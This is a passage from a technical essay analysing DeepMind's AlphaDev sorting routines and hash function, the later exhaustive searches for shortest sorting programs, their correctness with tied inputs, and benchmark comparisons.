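AlphaDev's routine for up to four items differs more from the human version, which checks the length of the list and then runs a separate network for two, three or four items. By the count above, those three networks alone take 8 + 18 + 28 = 54 instructions. AlphaDev's version sorts two items directly. For longer lists, it sorts the first three items and then checks whether there is a fourth. If so, a simplified routine puts the fourth item in its place among the other three.

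For 5, 2, 9, 4, the first stage gives 2, 5, 9, 4 and the second gives 2, 4, 5, 9. The second stage can fail on an arbitrary list of four because it requires the first three numbers to be in order already.

Among routines with jumps, shorter programs were not reliably faster. For routines without jumps, Mankowitz and colleagues measured correlations of 0.98 or more between length and running time, so searching for short programs also found fast ones. For routines with jumps, the correlation was about zero when sorting up to four items and −0.68 when sorting up to five, so longer programs tended to be faster in the latter case. In a programming-contest problem, AlphaDev's best program had 29 instructions and ran faster than a human one with 13 because it used additions and subtractions in place of slow multiplications. The search therefore used running time as the reward for tasks with jumps,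 and its routines for sorting up to three, four and five items ran 4% to 6% faster than the human versions.

### From assembly to C++

Libc++ has to work on many kinds of processor, so the DeepMind team worked out what the x86 assembly programs did and rewrote them in C++. Gelmi (2022) opened the review, *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, on 24 January and told LLVM's developers that reinforcement learning had generated the functions. Klauser (2022) closed the review and committed the code on 8 April, more than a year before the AlphaDev paper appeared.

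The C++ version uses two building blocks, an ordinary comparator and the swap move, which LLVM calls `__partially_sorted_swap`. According to a comment above the swap function, the second and third items must already be in order, but the function doesn't check this. Given 3, 2, 1, it produces 3, 2, 3.

The three-item routine consists of one comparator and one swap move. The five-item routine has three of each:

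| Step | List | Condition for the swap move |
|---|---|---|
| start | 5 4 3 2 1 | |
| comparator on 1 and 2 | 4 5 3 2 1 | |
| comparator on 4 and 5 | 4 5 3 1 2 | |
| swap move on 3, 4 and 5 | 4 5 1 2 3 | 4 and 5 are in order after the previous step |
| comparator on 2 and 5 | 4 3 1 2 5 | |
| swap move on 1, 3 and 4 | 1 3 2 4 5 | 3 and 4 are in order after the first swap move |
| swap move on 2, 3 and 4 | 1 2 3 4 5 | 3 and 4 are in order after the second swap move |

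The comparator on places 2 and 5 doesn't touch places 3 and 4, so the values there stay in the same order. Moving the comparator on places 4 and 5 below the first swap move would break the routine, even though every line would still do what its name suggests.

AlphaDev's shortest program for five items had 42 instructions, but the team based the library's routine on one with 43 because it led to more efficient C++. The three swap moves in the table each save one instruction, which explains the reduction from 46 to 43. The paper does not describe a move that saves the fourth instruction in the 42-instruction program.

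The library's four-item routine is the plain sorting network from the start of this section, with five comparators and no swap move. This is consistent with the tie at 28 instructions.

### Inconsistent comparison functions

C++ programmers can sort by any rule by supplying a function that returns whether one item should come before another. The results must be consistent. In particular, an item must never come before itself, so a function that uses ≤ instead of < is invalid.

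With an invalid comparison function such as ≤, the swap move can lose data. For example, the C++ code turns 2, 1, 1 into 2, 1, 2. The older library routine for three items only exchanges items, so an invalid function could leave them in the wrong order but could not lose one.

This doesn't happen in libc++, because AlphaDev's routines run only for numbers compared with the standard "less than" or "greater than". All other sorts still use the older code, with its conditional jumps. The library enforced that restriction with a custom test until August 2024, when LLVM's developers replaced the test with a standard mechanism.

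A different change to the same sorting code did cause trouble for users with invalid comparison functions. According to LLVM's commit history, this optimization left out some bounds checks on the assumption that the comparison function was consistent. If it was not, the program could read memory beyond the end of the list. The developers removed the optimization from the LLVM 16 release and in March 2023 added assertions, which are checks that a programmer can switch on. They estimated that 99.9% of users had assertions switched off. For those users, the compiler instead treats the assumption as true.

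By January 2024 the library had three kinds of check:

- tests for reads outside the list, which are cheap but cannot catch a list that merely ends up in the wrong order
- a debugging mode that asks each question in both directions, which at most doubles the number of comparisons
- a check of up to 100 items of the sorted result against one another.

A complete check would be too expensive, so the requirement on comparison functions remains partly a matter of trust.

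AlphaDev's routines were still in libc++ in the revision of 14 January 2025. The developers simplified the surrounding code in August 2024, reverted the change in September because it seemed to slow down sorting, and restored it in October. The simplified version was slower on small inputs but fixed an earlier slowdown on larger ones.

### How much was new

In *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, Mankowitz and Michi (2023) presented the result as the discovery of new algorithms that would "transform the foundations of computing". They compared the swap and copy moves with move 37, a surprising move that DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played against Lee Sedol in 2016. They reported that the routines made sorting in libc++ up to 70% faster for short lists and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items, and that this was the first change to this part of the library in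 over a decade.

Justine described the discovery more modestly, saying that one copy instruction is sometimes unnecessary. The two descriptions are compatible, because a deletion that people had overlooked in such heavily studied code is a real find. However, removing one instruction out of 18 cannot by itself make a routine 70% faster. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute the speedup to both the swap move and the absence of jumps, but don't say how much each contributed.

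Their own benchmarks allow a rough division. These are the reductions in running time for 32-bit whole numbers, compared with the old library:

| Items | Swap moves in the routine | Intel Skylake | ARMv8 | AMD Zen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 55% | 51% | 60% |
| 4 | 0 | 64% | 58% | 70% |
| 5 | 3 | 71% | 61% | 70% |

The four-item routine contains none of AlphaDev's discoveries, yet its speedup is as large as the others'. Like them, it has no conditional jumps. Such jumps slow the code here because a processor often mispredicts them when the numbers are random, as they were in the benchmark. Sorting networks without jumps existed long before AlphaDev, and human-written ones were the baseline it was compared with.

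The ARM results support the same reading. ARM processors have an instruction that selects one of two values and writes it to a third register, so a comparator needs no copy. Justine's ARM version of the three-item routine has 13 instructions and no copy for the swap move to remove, but the new library code still cut the time on ARM by half or more.

For long lists the benefit nearly disappears. At 262,144 items, running time fell by 1.0% on Skylake and 1.7% on ARMv8, with no significant change on Zen 2. For fractional numbers on Skylake, the new code was 1.2% slower at that length. Justine found that her own quicksort ran 7% faster on an Intel Core i9 when it used a simple insertion sort instead of the small routines.

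Random edits to a standard sorting network would have been enough to find the shorter programs that went into the library, without reinforcement learning. Mankowitz and colleagues built a rival search on the method behind STOKE, which makes random edits. When it started from a nearly optimal program, it matched AlphaDev's lengths for three, four and five items and used less computing time. Unlike AlphaDev, it never found a correct sort when it started from an empty program, and it did worse on routines with jumps.

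Mankowitz and colleagues also reported an exhaustive search proving that sorting three items takes at least 17 instructions. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) gives two shorter programs. The first has 14 instructions and uses a loop, and the second has 15 and no jumps. The second compares all three pairs, packs the results into one small number with `sbb` and `adc`, much as Massalin's sign function used its flags, and uses a table to look up where each item belongs. As with Massalin's shortest programs, the minimum can hold only for the instructions searched.

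The 15-instruction program also has an unstated precondition. Neri declares the items as ordinary signed integers, but `sbb` and `adc` read the carry flag, which gives the items' order as unsigned numbers, so a negative number counts as larger than any positive one. The program returns 0, 1, −1 for the inputs −1, 0, 1, although it is correct when all the inputs are positive.

Neri's last example was a plain C++ routine that compilers turn into 18 instructions. In his tests, it ran 6% to 29% faster than AlphaDev's 17-instruction routine, depending on the compiler and the processor. He gave no reason for the difference.

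### The four questions for AlphaDev's routines

1. Readable: yes. Each instruction only copies or compares, although a reader must know which way round a comparison works.
2. Checked: yes. The 13, 75 and 541 test orders cover every input, as long as the comparison is consistent.
3. Correctness explained: yes for the routines in the library, where each swap move needs two items that earlier steps have put in order. For the copy move, which the library does not use, the published explanation leaves out why its condition holds.
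4. Performance explained: mostly. The absence of jumps accounts for the bulk of the gain on short lists of random numbers, and the swap move for a small part on x86. The explanation depends on the compiler too, because the C++ source only encourages it to use conditional moves. Other methods can be much faster for long lists. Justine measured 1,155 megabytes a second for a Google library that sorts many numbers in parallel with vector instructions, against 275 for her quicksort.

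## All 5,602 shortest programs that sort three numbers

AlphaDev's search returned a handful of short sorting programs but did not show how many others there might be. In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, Ullrich and Hack (2024) found all 5,602 shortest programs for sorting three items, each 11 instructions long, and timed every one. AlphaDev's routine has 17 instructions, but six of them load the items from memory and store them back. Ullrich and Hack leave these out of their count, so their programs are the same length as AlphaDev's.

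### Searching with every order at once

The programs use four operations. `mov` copies one register to another, and `cmp` compares two registers. `cmovl` copies only if the last comparison was "less", and `cmovg` only if it was "greater". Each instruction names two registers, and copies go into the first. Sorting three numbers takes three registers plus a spare, so each instruction has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible forms, and there are about 7 × 10^19 possible programs of 11 instructions.

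The search runs each partial program on all six orders of 1, 2, 3 and keeps a table of the resulting registers and flags, with one row per order. A program is complete when every row reads 1, 2, 3.

The number of different rows measures progress. A comparator on places 2 and 3 reduces the six different lists to three, a comparator on places 1 and 3 reduces those to two, and a comparator on places 1 and 2 leaves only 1, 2, 3. The search extends the partial programs with the fewest different rows first, and it drops three kinds:

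- programs that have overwritten the last copy of a number in some row
- programs with a row that even its own shortest sorting program could not finish in the instructions left
- programs that reach the same table as an earlier one, because they behave identically from there on.

These rules always leave at least one shortest program. A riskier rule drops a partial program if it has more than k times as many different rows as the best program one instruction shorter. For three items, k = 2 keeps all 5,602 programs, k = 1.5 keeps 838 and k = 1 keeps 222. With k = 1, the search found a five-item program in 11 minutes on an ordinary computer. AlphaDev's reinforcement learning took about 1,050 minutes on Google's specialized chips, according to the AlphaDev paper.

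A second method supports the count. Ullrich and Hack gave the same six input orders to a general-purpose constraint solver, which found 33,612 programs. That is six times 5,602 because the solver also accepted programs that left the sorted numbers in the registers in any of the five other orders.

The 5,602 programs use only 23 different mixes of operations. Many differ only in the order of independent instructions or in register names.

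### Why four items need 20 instructions

The standard network for four items has five comparators of four instructions each, 20 in total. Ullrich and Hack spent two weeks searching all shorter programs without the risky rule and found no working program of 19 instructions. This explains why AlphaDev only matched the human benchmark for four items. With k = 1, a search of more than a week found over 2.2 million programs of 20 instructions.

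The proof depends on one search program being correct. Ullrich and Hack had no independent check like the one for three items, because none of the other methods they tried, including STOKE, could produce a four-item program.

The result also covers only these four operations with one spare register. It leaves out memory access, which can allow further savings. For five items, the shortest program Ullrich and Hack know of has about 33 instructions, or 43 with loads and stores, but AlphaDev found one with 42. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp (2024), in *Minimizing Sorting Networks at the Sub-Comparator Level*, explain that AlphaDev's program saves the extra instruction by reusing a register that it filled when it loaded an item from memory.

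### One of the 5,602, step by step

Ullrich and Hack print one of their programs. The items a, b and c start in rax, rbx and rcx, and rdi is the spare register. For 5, 8, 2 the program goes as follows:

| | Instruction | rax | rbx | rcx | rdi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | start | 5 | 8 | 2 | |
| 1 | `mov rdi, rax` | 5 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | `cmp rcx, rdi` (2 < 5) | 5 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | `cmovl rdi, rcx` | 5 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
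| 4 | `cmovl rcx, rax` | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | `cmp rbx, rcx` (8 > 5) | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | `mov rax, rbx` | 8 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 7 | `cmovg rbx, rcx` | 8 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | `cmovg rcx, rax` | 8 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| 9 | `cmp rax, rdi` (8 > 2) | 8 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | `cmovl rbx, rdi` | 8 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| 11 | `cmovg rax, rdi` | 2 | 5 | 8 | 2 |

Steps 1 to 4 are an ordinary comparator on a and c, which produces the smaller value m and the larger value M. Steps 5 to 8 are a comparator on b and M, which leaves the largest item in rcx and min(b, M) in rbx. Step 6 also leaves a copy of b in rax.

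A third comparator would now compare min(b, M) with m. The last three instructions compare b itself with m:

- If b < m, then b is the smallest item and is already in rax. Step 10 puts m in rbx.
- If b = m, both registers already hold the right value and nothing moves.
- If b > m, step 11 puts m in rax. The middle item is min(b, M), which is already in rbx.

The last case depends on m ≤ M, which the first comparator established. AlphaDev's swap move needs a similar condition. Ullrich and Hack point out that a compiler's usual removal of unnecessary copies can't find this saving, because finding it requires reasoning about minimums and maximums.

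### From a list of programs to a rule

Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp turned AlphaDev's way of saving instructions into a general method. An ordinary comparator begins by copying one of its two values to a spare register, in case the other instructions overwrite it. The copy is unnecessary if some register already holds the right value whenever the comparator does not swap.

The copy that AlphaDev's three-item routine leaves out is one example. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp's program writes a condition of this kind for every comparator in a network and uses a solver to check whether it always holds. This recovers all of AlphaDev's savings for three, six and eight items, and three of the four instructions AlphaDev saved for five items. For seven items it removes four instructions, two more than AlphaDev. The method also works on networks for up to 128 items, and for 32 items it saves at least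 17 instructions. The shorter programs need more registers, and some processors may not have enough.

Ullrich and Hack's list covers three items completely but doesn't help with seven or 128. An explanation of correctness has a practical use there, because the condition for a removable copy applies at every size.

### Why zeros and ones are not enough

By the zero-one principle, lists of zeros and ones are enough to test a sorting network. The documentation of djbsort (2026), a sorting library, explains why this holds for any program built only from minimum and maximum operations. If such a program outputs 27 before 18, we can replace every input of 27 or more with 1 and every other input with 0. Taking the minimum of two numbers and then replacing it gives the same result as replacing both numbers first, and the same is true of the maximum. The program therefore outputs a 1 before a 0 when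 run on the replaced inputs. So if a program puts every list of zeros and ones in order, it puts every other list in order too.

The djbsort tools go further by splitting a program into merging steps that each need very few tests. Four test lists are enough to show that a step correctly merges any three sorted numbers with any five. The tools checked the library's compiled code for every list length up to 1,024 in 71 minutes on a large server.

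This argument fails when comparing and moving are separate instructions, because the run on zeros and ones may not match the run on the original numbers. For example, if registers r1 to r4 hold 1, 2, 5 and 3, then `cmp r1, r2` followed by `cmovl r4, r3` sets r4 to 5, because 1 < 2. If every number of 4 or more is first replaced with 1 and the rest with 0, the comparison is between 0 and 0, so nothing moves and r4 stays 0. To match the original run, r4 would have to be 1, the replacement for 5.

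Ullrich and Hack therefore test every order of different numbers, which means 6 orders for three items, 24 for four and 120 for five. When they gave the constraint solver only some of the 24 orders for four items, it found a program in 23 minutes, but that program and all the others it found before the time limit were wrong.

### Equal numbers

Ullrich and Hack claim that a program that sorts every order of 1 to n sorts every input. They argue that their programs contain no constants and can only compare the items with one another, and that the order of equal items doesn't matter. The claim is false. The following counterexample, which is not from their paper, sorts two items and starts with 0 in the spare register s:

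| Instruction | Input 1, 2 | Input 2, 1 | Input 5, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cmp r1, r2` | less | greater | equal |
| `cmovl s, r1` | s = 1 | | |
| `cmovg s, r2` | | s = 1 | |
| `cmovg r2, r1` | | r2 = 2 | |
| `mov r1, s` | r1 = 1 | r1 = 1 | r1 = 0 |
| Result | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 0, 5 |

When the numbers are equal, neither `cmovl` nor `cmovg` moves anything. The tests use only different numbers, so they never trigger the fault. The example refutes the general claim, but it doesn't show that any published program fails. The example has five instructions and an ordinary comparator has four, so a search for the shortest programs would not return it.

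If step 9 of the printed program compares rbx with rdi instead of rax with rdi, the program still sorts all six orders of three different numbers, but it turns 4, 7, 4 into 7, 4, 7. The two versions produce identical tables, including flags, at every step of the search. The altered version also has 11 instructions and uses the same four operations, so it qualifies as one of the 5,602 unless the count treats the two versions as one. Therefore, probably fewer than 5,602 of the programs sort every input.

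The printed program sorts equal numbers correctly, because the three cases above cover b = m and the argument allows m = M. Ullrich and Hack report no test with equal numbers for the other programs. Their speed test for single lists drew random values between −10,000 and 10,000, so only about one list in 6,700 contained a tie. Three numbers can be ordered in seven ways that include a tie, so testing all 5,602 programs on each would take fewer than 40,000 runs.

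AlphaDev's tests did include all seven orders with ties. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp use "greater or equal" for both conditional moves in a comparator, so a tie counts as a swap rather than a third case. Ullrich and Hack left the "or equal" instructions out of their search because they thought ties did not matter. Programs built from minimum and maximum instructions don't have this problem, since the minimum and maximum of 5 and 5 are both 5.

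### Two rival designs

The programs in mimicry's *Faster Sorting Beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev* (2023), like Neri's 15-instruction program, compute where each item belongs instead of swapping pairs. The company used its own tool for finding functions.

For three items, the program counts how many of the first two are less than or equal to the last. For 5, 8, 2 the count is 0, so the 2 goes first. The program then compares 5 with 8 and looks up their places in a small table. It counts an equal item only if that item comes earlier in the list, so equal items always get different places.

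Like Neri's program, mimicry's 14-instruction version reads the carry flag and works only for unsigned numbers. Its version for signed numbers is three instructions longer and first adds 2^31 to each number. This turns −1 into 2,147,483,647 and 1 into 2,147,483,649, so they stay in the right order.

A third version uses vector instructions, which work on several numbers at once, and has only nine instructions. In mimicry's own tests, it took 13% to 41% less time than AlphaDev's routine on three types of processor but 9% more on AMD's Zen+. mimicry attributes the slowdown to Zen+'s slow instructions for loading and storing three numbers with a register that holds four.

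### Programs of the same length run at different speeds

Ullrich and Hack timed every program by itself on random lists of three, then inside quicksort and mergesort on lists of up to 20,000 items. They ranked more than 5,600 programs in each test. The table gives milliseconds, with ranks in brackets:

| Program | Alone | In quicksort | In mergesort |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastest of the 5,602 | 5.8 (1) | 759 (1) | 1,223 (2) |
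| handwritten C++ with swaps | 6.6 (928) | 778 (633) | 1,318 (3,667) |
| AlphaDev | 6.7 (1,494) | 787 (1,129) | 1,297 (2,113) |
| Neri | 7.1 (4,483) | 776 (546) | 1,220 (1) |
| mimicry | 8.0 (5,569) | 782 (845) | 1,327 (4,202) |
| slowest of the 5,602 | 10.9 (5,614) | 982 (5,623) | 1,595 (5,623) |

Mankowitz and colleagues found that length predicts speed almost perfectly for programs that sort three items. Their sample contained programs of different lengths, with running times that differed by only about a seventh. Among programs of equal length, the slowest took 88% longer than the fastest. A search that rewards only short programs would score these equally.

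The comparison slightly overstates the speed of the best of the 5,602, because the lowest of thousands of timings is partly due to luck. Ullrich and Hack also chose each competitor's best program separately for each test, so a row can represent more than one program. The instruction counts for Neri's entry in quicksort and mergesort match his 15-instruction program, which puts negative numbers in the wrong place, an error that a speed test wouldn't reveal.

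The choice of benchmark can change which routine is faster. Neri found his plain C++ routine faster than AlphaDev's when he drew the 13 possible orders of three items equally often, so more than half of his lists contained ties. In Ullrich and Hack's test of single lists, where ties were rare, AlphaDev's routine was faster than Neri's best. mimicry reported that its signed version was at least as fast as AlphaDev's on every processor it tried, but it was slower than AlphaDev's in Ullrich and Hack's test.

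The fastest program beat AlphaDev's by 16% in the test of single lists, but by only 4% when used inside quicksort and 6% inside mergesort. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (Aly, Jensen and ElAarag, 2025) reports much larger gains, with mergesort running at least 1.5 times as fast on random lists. However, its baseline split lists all the way down to single items, so the result shows that stopping earlier helps. It does not show how AlphaDev's routines compare with other short ones. The paper reports little benefit for quicksort on random lists.

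### What a processor does with eleven instructions

Register names such as rax are only labels. Each time an instruction writes to a register, the processor assigns the label to a new storage slot, a technique called register renaming. The processor can then perform a plain copy by pointing two labels at the same slot. Ullrich and Hack explain that such a copy needs no arithmetic unit, although it still takes up space in the instruction cache and time to decode. Deleting a copy therefore saves less than deleting a comparison.

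Instructions that don't need each other's results can run at the same time. Those that do form a dependency chain, and the longest chain, the critical path, limits the speed however many units the processor has. Suppose that comparisons and conditional moves take one cycle each, copies take none, and there are always enough units. The printed program's results are then ready at these times:

| Result | Cycle |
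|---|---|
| comparison of a with c | 1 |
| m and M | 2 |
| comparisons of b with M and of b with m | 3 |
| smallest and largest items | 4 |
| middle item | 5 |

A standard network for three items takes six cycles, because each of its three comparators needs a result from the one before. The printed program takes one cycle less because its last comparison uses b, which is available from the start, instead of waiting for min(b, M). The faulty version with `cmp rbx, rdi` waits for min(b, M), so it also takes six cycles.

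The instruction mix explains part of the spread in speed. In the test of single lists, the slowest program used eight conditional moves and no copies between registers. A conditional move depends on the flags, the new value and the old content of its destination, so register renaming cannot eliminate it and it lengthens dependency chains. In such a program, only a conditional move can fill the spare register, and a tie can leave it unfilled, as in the two-item example. The program is therefore a good candidate for a test with equal numbers.

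The instruction mix doesn't explain why the fastest program beat AlphaDev's, because both have three comparisons, six conditional moves and eight other moves, counting loads and stores. Ullrich and Hack made AlphaDev's routine for sorting five items faster by moving its loads to the beginning and its stores to the end, which suggests that instruction order matters too.

The 2.2 million programs for four items were too many to time, so they were scored by critical path and by instruction, with 1 point for a copy, 2 for a comparison and 4 for a conditional move. The standard network has 5 copies, 5 comparisons and 10 conditional moves, for a score of 55, and each copy that becomes a conditional move adds 3. The best of 4,000 low-scoring programs took 9.4 milliseconds when timed by itself, compared with 10.4 for AlphaDev's program and 8.8 for mimicry's.

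Simulators can give a fuller account. Abel and Reineke's *uiCA* (2021) models the pipeline of Intel's Core processors and predicts how many cycles a piece of code takes when it repeats in a loop. *Facile* (2023) predicts the same quantity from the slowest stage of the pipeline or the longest dependency chain, so it can identify the bottleneck and estimate the effect of speeding up that stage.

Ullrich and Hack report using uiCA only on programs built from minimum and maximum instructions, not on the 5,602. Their eight-instruction program of this kind for three items took 4.57 milliseconds, faster than any of the 5,602, and according to uiCA, more of its instructions could run at the same time than in the standard network. They did their timing on an AMD processor, which uiCA would not have modelled. The printed code for the eight-instruction program uses instructions for unsigned numbers,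 so it would put −1 after 1.

### The four questions for the three-item programs

1. Readable: yes. Each program has 11 copies, comparisons and conditional moves.
2. Checked: on all six orders of different numbers, but not on ties, so the list probably includes some programs that fail. The case argument above proves the printed program for every input.
3. Correctness explained: yes for the printed program, which needs m ≤ M before its last three instructions. The rule for removable copies explains AlphaDev's savings, but nobody has published an explanation for each of the other programs.
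4. Performance explained: only in outline. Cheap copies and short dependency chains account for some of the differences. Ullrich and Hack found the fastest program by timing them all, and they give no reason why it won or why the ranks change inside quicksort and mergesort.

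## AlphaDev's hash function and correctness that is only statistical

After the sorting routines, DeepMind's researchers used AlphaDev to speed up a hash function in Abseil, Google's open-source C++ library. They worked on the part that takes keys of 9 to 16 bytes. A test could try every input to the sorting routines, but that is impossible here because there are 2^128 keys of 16 bytes alone. There is also no single correct hash value for a key.

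### What a hash table needs

To look up an item in a hash table, a program hashes the item's key, such as a user name, into a number and uses that number to go straight to a slot. When keys collide in one slot, a lookup may have to compare several of them. Hentschel, Sirin and Idreos write in *Entropy-Learned Hashing* that a typical query in a standard database benchmark may do half its work in hash tables.

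The only absolute requirement for a hash function is that it always return the same number for the same key while the program runs. A function that returns 0 for every key meets this requirement. The table would still find every item, but with 1,000 keys each lookup would need about 500 comparisons.

Programmers therefore also want a function that spreads its inputs well. This specification is incomplete because it leaves out which inputs. There are 2^128 keys of 16 bytes and only 2^64 hash values, so on average 2^64 keys share each value. Every fixed function has enormous sets of keys that all collide, but a program using a good function is unlikely to encounter such a set.

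If the keys are known in advance, a programmer can build a hash function with no collisions. According to MIT's *A new method to boost the speed of online databases*, such functions take longer to compute, and each dataset needs its own. A general library has to handle keys that aren't known in advance.

### A proof for a randomly chosen function

One way around this is to choose the function at random when the program starts. Take a prime number p larger than any key, and a table with m slots. Pick a at random from 1 to p − 1 and b from 0 to p − 1, and put the key x in slot

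h(x) = ((a·x + b) mod p) mod m

where "mod" gives the remainder after division. For any two different keys x and y, the chance of a collision is at most 1/m:

1. Let r = (a·x + b) mod p and s = (a·y + b) mod p. Apart from multiples of p, they differ by a·(x − y). Since p is prime and divides neither a nor x − y, r and s are different.
2. The difference r − s determines a, and then r determines b. So each of the p(p − 1) choices of a and b gives its own pair (r, s). There are also p(p − 1) pairs of different numbers below p, so every pair is equally likely.
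3. The keys collide only if r and s leave the same remainder when divided by m. For any r, at most (p − 1)/m of the p − 1 possible values of s do so, which gives a chance of at most 1/m.

For example, the keys 3 and 11 always collide in an eight-slot table if the slot is the remainder after dividing by 8. With p = 17, only 20 of the 272 choices of a and b make them collide, or 7.4%, which is below the limit of 12.5%.

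If a table has at least as many slots as keys, each key shares its slot with fewer than one other key on average. This is true for every set of keys, as long as whoever supplies them doesn't know a and b. But the function is slow. For 16-byte keys, p has to exceed 2^128, so the numbers no longer fit in a register and the function needs several multiplications.

### One multiplication in place of two

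Abseil's function treats short and long keys differently. For keys of 9 to 16 bytes it reads two 64-bit numbers, lo (the first eight bytes) and hi (the rest), and combines them with a seed, a starting number that usually changes from run to run. The old code added lo to the seed, multiplied by a fixed constant K, and combined the upper and lower halves of the 128-bit product by exclusive-or. It then did the same again with hi. Abseil later used AlphaDev's version instead:

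1. Rotate lo right by 53 places, so that the bits that drop off at the right come back at the left.
2. Add K to the seed. Call the result S.
3. Add S to the rotated lo.
4. Combine S with hi by exclusive-or.
5. Multiply the results of steps 3 and 4.
6. Combine the two halves of the product by exclusive-or.

The second multiplication in the old code could not start until the first had finished, so removing one shortens the critical path. Mankowitz and Michi reported that the new code was 30% faster for keys of this length, and estimated in June 2023 that programs were running it trillions of times a day. Abseil's developers had added it in January 2023.

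### What the evidence was

According to a comment in the code, the team ran the search on inputs from small speed tests, keys that differ in only a few bits, and inputs from SMHasher. SMHasher is a widely used test suite that runs hash functions on large families of keys and looks for collisions and patterns. The team then picked a candidate that also did well in larger benchmarks. Since the search used SMHasher's inputs, a good SMHasher result is weak evidence that the function works well on other keys.

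On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, someone who had reviewed the work for the project wrote that AlphaDev's hash function "almost passed smhasher", a test suite for such functions, and spread keys well on real workloads. The reviewers thought this good enough to try in production, and they did not roll it back. The reviewer didn't name the tests it failed, and described what the search had converged on as incomprehensible to humans.

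Experience in production is useful, but it can miss many flaws in a hash function, because spreading keys poorly only makes a table slower and doesn't cause an error. *Replacing StringHasher with rapidhash*, by sesse, proposed a new string hash for Chromium, the browser project behind Chrome. The hash in use was a 2013 implementation that fails nearly all the SMHasher tests.

Lower hash quality can also cancel out the time saved by a faster function. In December 2022, a month before adding AlphaDev's routine, Abseil's developers removed a special mixing step for ARM processors. The step slowed the function down on Apple's and Amazon's chips, and on the one processor where it helped, its lower quality offset much of the gain.

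### Two keys that often collide

Another Hacker News commenter was disappointed that DeepMind had tuned a function on benchmarks instead of designing a fast one with a proof. The commenter argued that test suites catch only the most common weaknesses, and that tuning on a fixed set of inputs may only change which inputs the function handles badly.

AlphaDev's six steps do have such a bad set. The following example is not from the discussion, but anyone can work it out from the code. For small numbers, rotating right by 53 places in a 64-bit register is the same as multiplying by 2,048. Take two 16-byte keys:

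| | lo | hi | Rotated lo | Product in step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key A | 1 | 4,096 | 2,048 | (S XOR 4,096) × (S + 2,048) |
| Key B | 2 | 2,048 | 4,096 | (S XOR 2,048) × (S + 4,096) |

If the bits of S worth 2,048 and 4,096 are both zero, combining either number with S by exclusive-or is the same as adding it. Both products are then (S + 2,048) × (S + 4,096), so the keys get the same hash value. If S is random, this happens for one seed in four. By contrast, with the random multiply-and-add function and a table of a million slots, the probability that any given pair of keys collides is at most one in a million.

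The same thing happens to many other keys with few 1-bits. Among the 4,096 keys of 16 bytes with exactly one 1-bit in each half, 496 pairs collide when half the bits of S are zeros, whereas a random function would almost certainly produce no collisions. This may be related to the near miss on SMHasher, but the public account is too brief to tell.

These collisions do little harm in a hash table, because each involves only two keys and adds one comparison. But if hi equals S, the product is 0 for every lo, so 2^64 keys share one hash value. An attacker would have to know S to exploit this.

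### Whether tables need proofs

The reply on Hacker News was that table hashing rarely needs proofs. Every lookup pays for computing the hash, whether or not there is a collision, so a slightly worse function that runs faster can be the better choice. Only a benchmark on realistic data can show which is faster. The developers of Carbon, an experimental programming language, made the same trade openly. In comments mirrored on GitVerse, they accept "significant avalanche problems for small keys" in return for very low latency. (Avalanche is the property that changing one input bit flips about half the output bits.)

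The participant who wanted a proof answered that this confuses two kinds of guarantee. A cryptographic hash function must resist attackers who can see its output, and it is slow. The guarantee for hash tables is much weaker and concerns only the random choice of the function. Fast functions such as UMASH have it. Without it, an attacker can send a server keys that all collide. Rust's default hash function is designed to resist such attacks.

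Which side is right depends on where the table's keys come from. If nobody chose the keys to cause collisions, the colliding pairs in AlphaDev's routine hardly matter, while a 30% saving might. A table that takes keys from untrusted sources needs the guarantee, and good benchmark results can't replace it. According to comments in Abseil's code, its seed is not currently meant as a security feature.

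### Why rotate by 53?

The only published reason for rotating by 53 is a comment in the code that this rotation "was found to be most often useful" when searching for hash functions with machine learning. The comment doesn't explain why it was useful.

A reader on Hacker News suspected overfitting. Rotating by 53 bits is the same as moving the key's characters round by six places and then rotating by five bits. If 53 works much better than 5, reordering the characters of every key in the same way would change the quality of the hash, which is undesirable in a general-purpose hash function. Someone suggested that the rotation might usefully move high bits into low positions, but had not looked at the code.

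The colliding pair above helps explain why the function uses a rotation. Without it, the keys (1, 2) and (2, 1), written as (lo, hi), would collide by the same argument. Swapped pairs of small numbers are common in real data, for instance as coordinates. With the rotation, the collisions move to (1, 4,096) and (2, 2,048), which are much rarer. Many other rotation amounts would also separate (1, 2) from (2, 1), and nobody has published a reason for preferring 53.

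### Constants found by search

Other hash functions contain numbers of this kind. In null program's *Prospecting for Hash Functions* (2018), a programmer searched for a better hash function for whole numbers than the classic ones he could find online, without first working through the mathematics. In 2022 he added that TheIronBorn had found better functions with a smarter technique, and that this work "completely eclipses" his own. As with the densest chess multipliers, there is no theorem for deciding when to stop searching.

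Instead of searching for constants, some programmers use the digits of a well-known number so that readers can see the choice has no hidden purpose. Abseil has a table of constants taken from the hexadecimal digits of π. The same digits appear in LLVM's string hash, where a comment calls them randomly generated and explains that the developers kept them because they are widely tested. The hash's developers describe its quality as good enough to pass all tests in SMHasher. A compiler can calculate its constant for dividing by 7 from a theorem, but test results are usually the only evidence that a hash constant is good.

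### What replaced the routine

Abseil no longer contains AlphaDev's hash. The library's change log lists no replacement up to the end of May 2024, but by August 2025 the copy of Abseil in Firefox's source code had a different routine for keys of 9 to 16 bytes. The new routine XORs lo with the seed and hi with K, multiplies the results, and combines the halves of the product. Like AlphaDev's hash, it uses a single multiplication, but it has no rotation. The code for keys of 17 to 32 bytes uses the same operation twice.

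The comment above the new routine describes how the routine can fail but does not mention AlphaDev. If one factor is zero, the other half of the key has no effect. For a 16-byte key, this happens for only one of the 2^64 possible values of each half. The new routine also avoids the collisions between keys A and B. Two keys now have swapped factors only if lo in one equals the exclusive-or of hi in the other, the seed and K, so a given pair can collide in this way for only one seed.

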